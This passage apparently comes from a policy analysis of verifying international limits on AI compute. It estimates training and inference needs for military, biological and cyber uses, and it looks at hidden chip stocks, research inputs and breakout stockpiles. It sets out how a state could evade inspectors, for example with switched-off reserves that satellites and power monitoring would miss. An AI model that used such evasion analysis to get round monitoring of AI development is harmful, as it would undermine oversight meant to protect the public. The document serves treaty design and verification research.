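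The evidence about novices applies only loosely to a state, which can employ trained biologists and give them a working laboratory. Experts might gain more from a model than novices do because they are better at noticing its errors, or less because they already know much of what it could tell them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic thinks that its Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a company's judgement, not a measured result, but it applies more directly to a state than the trial does. If Anthropic is right, the most important AI for a state's biological programme may be a frontier general model, which would require far more compute than any narrow biological model.

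### What a compute limit can catch

The compute needed by the systems in the three domains differs by a factor of up to 400 million. The times below assume 40 per cent utilisation and no interruptions.

| System | Domain | Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100e | Time on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian image classifier | Stand-in for military perception | 4 × 10^18 at most | 10 minutes | 1 second |
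| AlphaFold | Biology | 1.5 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 1 hour |
| ESM-2 | Biology | 4 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| US biological threshold of 2023 | Biology | 10^23 | 6 months | 7 hours |
| ESM3 | Biology | 10^24 | 5 years | 3 days |
| Evo 2 | Biology | 2.2 × 10^24 | 11 years | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General; military planning | 3 × 10^24 | 15 years | 9 days |
| GPT-4 | General | 2.1 × 10^25 | 105 years | 2 months |
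| Frontier model of April 2026, on trend | General; cyber | 1.7 × 10^27 | 8,500 years | 14 years |

A limit on compute would not restrict perception and guidance models for drones, because anyone with a few chips can train them. Progress depends on sensor data, field tests and the ability to manufacture drones, so a treaty meant to restrict these weapons would have to count the drones themselves.

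Planning systems and cyber attacks both depend on general models, so a limit on training compute can stop a state from training better ones. The state would still have its existing models, which are good enough for routine intelligence work and attacks on badly defended networks. Training compute matters most for cyber attacks, because the hardest targets seem to require a model at or near the frontier. For those targets, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would be a serious violation, while a stock of 1,000 would be useful mainly for improving a permitted model.

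The limit for narrow biological models would have to be so low that inspectors could hardly enforce it. A set of 16 chips, legal under MIRI's draft, could repeat ESM-2's training in ten weeks and reach the 2023 threshold in six months. Training a model the size of Evo 2 in 180 days would take about 360 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the smallest reference stock.

The parties couldn't sensibly solve this by setting the same low limit for every kind of model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, if earlier trends continue, about 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and about 81 will have passed 10^26. A limit of 10^23 would apply to far more models, most of them harmless. A special threshold for biology would avoid that, but inspectors would then have to know what data a run uses, which they couldn't learn from the number of chips or the power they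 draw.

Monitoring laboratories, materials and trained staff is therefore a more promising way to detect a biological programme than looking for a few hundred chips. But an agreement on compute could not rely on the Biological Weapons Convention for this monitoring, because the Convention bans such weapons without having inspectors of its own.

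## Running the model: how many copies a hidden stock can support

A trained model gives a state no advantage until the state runs it, and running it can take more computation than training it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, while running the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Running the model therefore uses as much computation as training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens, and a million copies writing 50 tokens per second each would process that many in about ten days.

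Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards the compute needed to process it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion are active for each token.

### From chips to copies

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run at once is

copies = chips × useful FLOP/s per chip ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

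If the model has 100 billion active parameters and each copy generates 50 tokens per second, each copy needs 10^13 operations per second. If an H100e delivers 10^14 useful operations per second, a tenth of its peak speed, it can run ten copies. The three reference stocks would support 100,000, one million and ten million copies.

These inputs are reasonable but uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. It also estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 H100e for inference could perform about 10^25 operations a day, or 2.4 × 10^14 per second for each H100e. By that standard, the 10^14 assumed here is slightly cautious.

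Epoch AI tried two ways of converting copies of a model into human workers. People think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy that runs around the clock at 50 tokens per second writes 4.3 million tokens a day, which matches the daily output of 18 people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate a copy does the work of between half a person and five people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, on tasks that AI can do at all. At the same ratio, 100,000 H100e would do the work of about 1.5 million people. Treating one copy as one worker is therefore a fair rough guide, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

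### Why memory reduces the number

The formula counts only arithmetic. To answer a request, a model first processes the whole input at once and stores the intermediate results in the chips' memory, in the key-value cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and that copy's cache from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that arithmetic limits how fast the model reads the input, while memory limits how fast it writes the answer.

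Copies that run together can share each fetch of the parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. Copies doing different work can't share a cache in the same way. The cache grows in proportion to the context, which is all the text the model is working from. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, so it would take about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

Epoch AI calculated that 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running this model could generate 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 and only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Those chips have about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing speed, or nearly 9 million H100e. At the same rates, Blackwell chips totalling 100,000 H100e would generate about 230 million tokens per second with the shortest inputs, which is more than Epoch AI's rough figure of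 130 million for all of Google's services. With the longest inputs they would generate fewer than 6 million, enough for about 115,000 copies, whereas the simple formula gives 3.1 million copies for a model of this size.

That calculation underestimates how many copies can run on long tasks, because it assumes the model reprocesses the whole input for every request. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) mostly adds to text it has already processed, so it can reuse its cache. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more realistic test. It replays recorded coding sessions, with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens, and measures the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed.

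NVIDIA reports that one of its GB300 chips served 57.5 agents in this test and one of its older H200s served 1.4, at 30 tokens per second each. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. The formula predicts 34 agents per H100e for such a model. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it managed 23 per H100e, or two-thirds of the prediction. An H200 counts as one H100e and managed a twenty-fourth of it. (Artificial Analysis lists the slowest speed in its test as 20 tokens per second, not 30, which would make both shortfalls larger.)

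The H200 seems to have done poorly mainly because it has too little memory. Even at half a byte each, the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 800 gigabytes, and a server with eight H200s has about 1,100, which leaves little room for the agents' caches. Quilici and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect between two newer chips. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory than the B200, but once the parameters were loaded it had room for about twice as much cached text. Poor tuning may also explain part of the H200's shortfall. NVIDIA submitted the GB300's configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's and warns that it may have room for improvement.

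The H100e is therefore a much worse unit for inference than for training. In this test, two stocks with the same number of H100e could differ 16-fold in the number of agents they support, although AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calls processing speed a strong proxy for inference compute. A hidden stock that a state smuggled in or held back years ago would consist of old chips, and would be far better at training a model than at running it for thousands of agents. The gap between new and old chips is even greater per megawatt, which matters to a state that has trouble hiding its electricity use. NVIDIA gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, counting only the power that the chips draw.

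Real work may also need longer contexts than the test used. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median input was 88,000 tokens, and one in ten was longer than 272,000. The best models may be larger too. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single server of eight B200s.

The next table applies the measured shortfalls to the example model with 100 billion active parameters. The rows for harder work assume contexts three times as long and three times as many active parameters, and that the number of copies falls in proportion to each increase.

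| Copies running at once | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1,000,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| New chips (GB300) | 68,000 | 680,000 | 6.8 million |
| New chips, harder work | 7,500 | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| Old chips (H200) | 4,100 | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| Old chips, harder work | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 |

So the million copies in the original example could turn out to be fewer than 5,000. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because a state with only old chips would tune them or choose a smaller model. But a state that insisted on running a model as large as Mythos on H200s might not do much better.

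Serving methods are also improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold. Some of the difference comes from newer chips with better memory, which a fixed hidden stock wouldn't include. The rest comes from software that the hidden stock's operators could install.

### How many copies each use needs

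The agent counts for the cyber campaign and military planning in this table are illustrative and probably generous. The chip requirements use the measured rates for new and old chips and do not allow for harder work, which could raise the requirements ninefold.

| Use | Agents at once | New chips needed | Old chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber campaign | 1,000 | 150 H100e | 2,400 H100e |
| Military planning | 10,000 | 1,500 H100e | 24,000 H100e |
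| A research workforce like Anthropic's | 30,000 | 4,400 H100e | 73,000 H100e |
| One agent per worker in an economy the size of America's | 160 million | 24 million H100e | 390 million H100e |

Inference hardly limits a cyber campaign. The Chinese attacker whom Lohn describes used about twenty models. AISI allowed each attempt on its practice networks up to 100 million tokens. By the simple formula, 10,000 H100e could process a thousand attempts of that length in under six hours, or perhaps six days with old chips. The quality of the model and the number of targets worth attacking would matter far more than the number of copies.

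Military planning is similar, though a commander in a crisis may want each answer quickly. An operator can speed up each copy only by running fewer copies on the same chips. But a headquarters has a limited number of decisions to make, and the Chinese military's request for sixteen H100s suggests that some of this work needs very little compute. A biological programme with a few dozen scientists asking questions would need fewer copies still.

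The limit starts to matter for research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its main internal platform. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier AI companies had around 10,000 staff combined in 2025, not all of them researchers. On new chips, even the smallest reference stock could run 30,000 agents if their work were no harder than the test. Running that many with longer contexts and a larger model would take about 40,000 H100e. On old chips, even the easier work would take up most of the middle stock.

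The agents would also compete with their own experiments for chips. A thousand agents that can test their ideas may achieve more than 30,000 that can't, so a hidden project with 100,000 H100e might use only a small part of them for inference. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a report arguing that limits on parallel work could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers. But Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, so 30,000 agents may soon seem a small workforce.

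None of the three stocks could run enough copies to staff a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which it used for research and to serve about a billion people. Epoch AI thinks the chips companies are now openly installing could support more agents than America has workers, but that is compute on the scale of the world's declared data centres. A state also couldn't keep a model secret if millions of workers used it. The advantages of a larger economy therefore depend on declared compute, and a hidden stock would add very little to them.

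### Trading training for inference

A state whose model isn't good enough can let it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* studied how far this can replace training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports a rule of thumb from that research that a technique can cut either training or inference compute by a factor of about ten by increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

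Inference can replace the most training when a computer can check the answers with little compute, because the model can then make many attempts and keep one that works. In such cases, Epoch AI found that up to a million times as much inference could replace up to a thousand times as much training. By the simple formula, a million attempts of 1,000 tokens each would take 100,000 H100e about 20 seconds. A weak model with many chips could therefore be useful for break-ins, which an attacker can test on a copy of the target's software, but nobody can check a war plan that way.

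Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same tradeoff between training and inference in newer models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. He reports that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, although those two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The actual increase in operations might be lower still if the models with less training were smaller, since they would then use fewer operations per token.

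If it takes 14 to 25 copies of a model with a tenth of the training to match one copy of the better model, a million copies could do the work of roughly 40,000 to 70,000. Making up for less training with more copies works well for a state that has a few hard questions to answer, but poorly for one that wants a large workforce.

There is also a limit to how much training a state can replace by running a model for longer. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also varies by task. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, while on an easier test the smaller model gained more. A cheating state presumably cares about hard problems, so it can't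 count on closing a large training gap by running a weak model for longer.

A state with few chips and plenty of time might prefer the opposite exchange, training a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. This takes extra computation once but reduces the computation needed to run every copy afterwards. According to Epoch AI, it can cut inference computation at most fivefold, in return for about 16 times as much training computation. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes a company that uses 10^26 FLOP on training and the same on inference. The company could double its output by using another 10^26 FLOP to run twice as many copies, or by putting that amount into training and running the original number of copies. Companies already lean towards more training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42 per cent a year relative to the size the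 rule recommends.

Longer reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer. With 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes an H100e about two seconds by the simple formula. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes more than three minutes. The reasoning also fills the cache, so fewer copies fit in memory.

Longer reasoning can still be worth the extra compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses charts from which the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that 100 times as much inference raised a model's score on a maths competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. He estimated that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 per cent, and that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI finds this interesting but inconclusive, because the charts have few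 data points and no numbers on the compute axis. If Ord is right, the reference stocks would support fewer useful workers than the number of copies suggests, because the best results would come from a few copies that reason for a long time.

### What monitoring of declared chips must cover

All these limits assume that the state runs its secret model only on hidden chips. If China signed an agreement that monitored training but not inference, it could in principle use most of the roughly 2 million H100e it had at the end of 2025 to run a secretly trained model, and the hidden stock would no longer limit the number of copies.

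*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives inspectors the wider task of confirming that declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that its reports account for all the work done in known data centres. The paper reviews methods meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and many of the technical ones still have to be built or tested against a determined cheater. Until they work, inspectors who know the size of a hidden stock can estimate what the state could train, but not how many copies it could run.

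## People, data and know-how that chips cannot replace

The estimates so far assume that a hidden project can make good use of its chips. To do that, it needs researchers who know how to build a frontier model, engineers who have run large clusters, data and practice tasks to train on, and methods that companies may never have published. Secrecy makes each of these harder to get.

### Researchers

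The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, according to MIRI, and people in the field commonly think a few hundred of them are critical. A MIRI researcher has guessed that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps 33 per cent of the present rate. The researcher calls such numbers "uncertain gut estimates" and offers no data for them. If the guess were right, and the rate is measured by the logarithm of the yearly gain, methods that now improve threefold a year would improve only 1.4-fold. A hidden project that depended on the world's published research would need about 13 years instead of four to close a hundredfold gap.

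The guess implies that a tenth of the technical staff produce two-thirds of the progress. That share may be too high, because other capable people would take over some of the missing work, and the 501st best researcher is probably not much worse than the 500th. It could be too low if the top people matter mainly because they decide what thousands of others work on.

Either way, the figure covers the whole field. A single project needs only enough good people for its own task, and there seems to be no published estimate of that number. If a few hundred people are critical to the entire frontier, a project that follows known methods could probably manage with fewer. A project that has to make discoveries during a halt would need more of the best people.

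A secret project can't advertise for researchers, and every person it hires could expose it. People are also likely to notice when a well-known researcher leaves a company and stops publishing. The state can offer high salaries, but the other parties can offer rewards for exposing the project. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. During a long halt, a patient state could also spend years training students whom no inspector has heard of.

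### Methods, and the chips needed to find them

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, though often surprisingly few. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's reported experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

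About two-thirds of the innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett could determine the hardware for only 23 of them, and about two-thirds of those used no more computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Nine took a negligible number of operations, in most cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. A limit of eight H100s, or of the computation used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

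Most of this work would therefore fit within the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and below the 10^22 FLOP threshold where the treaty starts to require approval. MIRI concludes that its chip controls alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation.

The experiments in Barnett's table add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden project with 10,000 H100e, the smallest reference stock, could perform them in less than five days at 40 per cent utilisation. Papers leave out most failed experiments, but even if the true total were ten times as high, the project could finish in six weeks.

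The main weakness of the study is that it mostly leaves out the computation needed to prove that a method still works in a large model. Barnett counted the computation in the paper that introduced each method, and only some of those papers included a large test. Later developers often supplied the proof using their own computation. The sample also leaves out post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s.

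Someone with 16 legal chips would have serious difficulty proving that a new method works at scale. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check the code of any declared run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved methods, so nobody could try out a new method in a declared run that large. But a state with 10,000 hidden H100e would pass 10^22 FLOP in 42 minutes and could test a method at the scale of GPT-4 in about two months, though not at the scale of today's frontier models.

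A project that can run experiments with little compute may still need ideas from outside. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and the true share is probably lower because companies tend to cite their own work.

Theft is another way to get unpublished methods. Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect, and doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state. Without leaks, outsiders would learn only what the open-source community knows. Anthropic seems to agree that a short description could be enough to help a rival. When it let the nonprofit METR review its rate of progress in 2026, it removed the explanation of what was driving the speed-up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the explanation "risks handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly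 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also gave a commercial reason, so this is only weak evidence of how useful the details would be.

### Whether more staff can make up for fewer chips

Barnett's figures suggest that good researchers can achieve a lot with little compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research staff and research compute. If σ is well above 1, a project can replace one with the other. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in a fixed proportion, like buses and drivers.

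Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper over that time relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. In this baseline version, σ is 2.58, so staff and compute replace each other easily.

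They then tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model. Each experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow, so companies need more compute just to run as many experiments as before. In this version they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

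The difference matters a lot to a project short of chips. The last column here applies their formula to a project that loses 90% of its research compute, assuming staff and compute started with equal weight.

| Version of the estimate | σ | Staff needed to make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| Baseline, data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 3.7 times as many |
| Baseline, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 24 times as many |
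| Frontier experiments | −0.10, treated as zero | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave results qualitatively similar to the main ones. That seems to understate how much the 0.89 estimate differs, because when σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however many people the project employs.

The frontier-experiments version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls the findings inconclusive.

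Which version fits a hidden project probably depends on the project's aim. A project that repeats known methods can learn most of what it needs from small experiments, as in the baseline, but one trying to pass the frontier has to test new methods at close to full size. Inspectors could hold a project back by denying it either staff or chips if the two can't replace each other, but would have to restrict both if they can.

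### Training data and practice tasks

Text for pre-training is the easiest input to hide. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives. A state could collect the text before the agreement or get it from a company that holds it legally.

Good task environments are harder to obtain. These are simulated settings for reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model has succeeded, such as a copy of a company's software with a flaw to find. Scher lists high-quality environments among the assets that AI companies should protect from theft. Nobody can say how many a hidden project would need or what they would cost, since Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data had contributed more to progress than better training recipes,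 so a project that saved money on environments or other data could end up with a less capable model.

Secrecy rules out hiring thousands of outside contractors to write tasks, unless the state uses a legitimate company as a front. A secret model also has no customers whose complaints show where it fails. For some purposes, though, the state is better placed than any company, because its hackers and weapons engineers know which problems they want solved.

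AI can write much of the material, but mainly for subjects in which a computer can check the answers.

### Experience with large clusters

Running thousands of chips as one machine is a separate skill. Nine of the innovations in Barnett's table are techniques for doing this, such as dividing a model among many chips. Six of the nine took a negligible number of operations, because a few training steps are enough to show whether the technique works. But the engineers often needed a lot of hardware at once. Five of the nine used hardware faster than 50 H100s combined, and the two largest used hardware faster than 400.

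A ban on clusters of more than 16 chips would therefore slow this research for everyone without a hidden stock. The smallest reference stock is about 20 times as fast as the largest cluster in that part of the table. Most of the techniques are already public, so a hidden project would mainly need people who have used them and know what goes wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this experience is worth. Under a managed pace, engineers at declared data centres gain it legally, and a government could quietly transfer a few dozen of them to a hidden project. Under a halt, large clusters would still serve users of existing models, but only a hidden project would practise large training runs, so the skill would fade elsewhere.

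### Which inputs inspectors can observe

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, but only eight are aimed at covert projects: whistleblowers, two kinds of intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detection, sting operations, and public warnings from leaders that secret work is a serious offence. Of the rest, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five to the use of declared chips, and three to stopping the spread of models, methods and data.

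Most of those eight work through people. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective. The others have weaker records. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

| Input | How inspectors might observe it | What they would probably miss |
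|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence on hiring, sting operations | Newly trained staff with no public record; AI systems that do research |
| Unpublished methods | Review of research code, papers and declared training runs | Methods that the project finds or steals and uses only on hidden chips |
| Data and task environments | Review of the data used on declared chips | Copies on ordinary drives; tasks written inside the project |
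| Cluster engineering | Auditors and activity records at declared companies | Skills that engineers learned legally before they moved |

Reviewing declared runs also guards against a kind of cheating that needs few hidden chips, in which a state develops a method on a small secret cluster and then uses it in a large declared data centre. Inspectors who saw unfamiliar code there would have reason to ask where it came from. They couldn't yet check training data in the same way, because the techniques for proving which data went into a model need more work.

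People are thus the input that inspectors have the best chance of finding, at least while AI research needs them.

### AI systems as research staff

AI companies already give much of their research work to their own models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" still means working under human supervision.

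A more independent review by METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was making about twice as much progress per year as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to using AI in research, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered strongest.

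In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do research without human guidance. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

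The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at this. Their judgement was much worse. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the set-up's automated reviewer criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

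Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and newer models may do better. The test is also more relevant to some hidden projects than others. Catching up with a known model mostly means improving scores that a computer can measure, which agents do well, but passing a frozen frontier requires someone to choose the right questions and notice when an approach has failed.

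For now, then, AI can replace many of a project's engineers but few of its best researchers. That makes the project easier to hide, since 50 people leave fewer traces than 500. The remaining people also limit what it can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the most that research capacity can reach with unlimited compute:

maximum capacity = L ÷ (1 − a)^(1 ÷ (1 − s))

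*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) implies that the last few research tasks AI becomes able to do matter most, because the limit on what human researchers can achieve with AI rises steeply as AI takes over those tasks and disappears once it can do everything. The limit also depends on s, which is below 1 and measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If s is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, 100 people with AI can at most match 400 people working without it. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, they can match up to 10,000.

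AI models that do the work of staff are also using a growing share of research chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They also calculate that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 per cent and rising. A hidden project that crossed that threshold could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, although a shortage of compute for experiments might still stop it.

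A state could use permitted AI models as staff, so the date of the agreement matters here too. Scher suggests keeping new models poor at research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data, but this would not affect models that already exist. If those models could do all of the staff's work by the time the parties signed, a hidden project would need only chips.

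## Stockpiles kept for a sudden breakout

A state can leave its hidden chips switched off until it decides to quit the agreement or the agreement collapses.

A reserve is much easier to hide than a working data centre. A reserve of 100,000 H100s would consist of 12,500 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in one large warehouse. The servers draw about 100 megawatts when running, give off nearly all of it as heat, and need technicians around the clock. In storage, they need only a dry building and a few guards. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for data centres, and neither would reveal a reserve. Fewer people would also know about it, so fewer could report it. The main evidence would be the gap in the sales records, which is the same whether or not the chips are running.

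The state also needs somewhere to run the chips once the breakout begins. A site with a 100-megawatt connection and no obvious purpose would attract attention, so the state would do better to use the power supply of an existing factory or power station. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam. Preparing more in advance would let the state start faster, but it would also leave more for inspectors to find.

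### How long a breakout takes

Breakout time is the sum of three stages:

breakout time = installing and powering the chips + training or improving a model + putting the model to use

The table assumes that a crew can install and test 100 servers a day, that the state has one, three and ten crews for the three stocks, and that the sites already have power. It also allows a week to put the model to use, which may be enough for a cyberattack but not for anything that requires factories. These assumptions are guesses. The training times are for either a post-training run of 10^24 FLOP at 10 per cent utilisation or a new frontier-sized run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 40 per cent. They are calculated from those figures, except that post-training is given a minimum of eight days. The calculation alone would give about a day or less for the two larger stocks, but rounds of reinforcement learning must run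 in sequence, and DeepSeek's longest run took about eight days.

| Stage | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1,000,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and test the whole stock | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Improve a permitted model | 12 days | 8 days (the minimum) | 8 days (the minimum) |
| Or train a new frontier-sized model | 32 years | 3.2 years | 4 months |
| Put the model to use | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
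| Total with an improved model, including the eight-day minimum | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Total with a new model | 32 years | 3.3 years | 8 months |

A state with a larger stock could begin improving a model once it had installed the first 10,000 chips, which would cut the total time to three to five weeks for any of the stocks. If it had wired up the servers in advance, installation would take only a few days.

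A breakout succeeds if it takes less time than the other parties need to notice, decide and act. Nobody seems to have measured how long they would need. If they took two months, they would be too late to stop the state from improving a permitted model, but would still have months to stop it from training a new frontier-sized one. Their declared chips would also already be running, and a rival with 10 million H100e could do the frontier-sized run in 12 days by the same arithmetic. The state therefore couldn't use its reserve to beat rivals that chose to race it.

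The quick route needs so few chips that a state would hardly need a reserve for it. The state could have made the same improvement secretly, years earlier, by running 1,000 H100e for about four months. A large reserve is more useful for running copies of a model. The state could train the model on a small working stock and keep the rest of its chips boxed until it needed hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

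### How a reserve ages

Chip generations have been used in frontier training for about four years. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), IFP expects that period to shrink because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three. Chips still have value after their frontier use ends, however. In December 2025, three years after the H100 came out, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of its generation. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's newer B300s.

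That penalty could grow quickly if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 supports and the H200 doesn't. For the same money, H200s supply 70 per cent as much training compute as B300s when both use 8-bit numbers, but would supply only 20 per cent as much if the B300s used 4-bit numbers. IFP found no evidence that anyone had yet trained this way at scale. Manufacturers also eventually stop supporting old chips. A state can keep the programs that worked when it boxed the servers, but newer training code may not run on those machines. Forethought suggests deliberately making this worse by designing the declared projects' software and hardware so closely together that the software runs badly on anything else.

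Chips also break. In the online debate about dismantling the chip industry, a reader said that they mostly fail after about five years of use, while a MIRI researcher knew of no good estimate. If half the working chips fail every five years, 13 per cent fail each year and a quarter are left after ten years. There seems to be no published failure rate for AI chips in storage, but they presumably fail much more slowly because they avoid heat and electrical stress. If 2 per cent failed each year, 82 per cent would be left after ten years.

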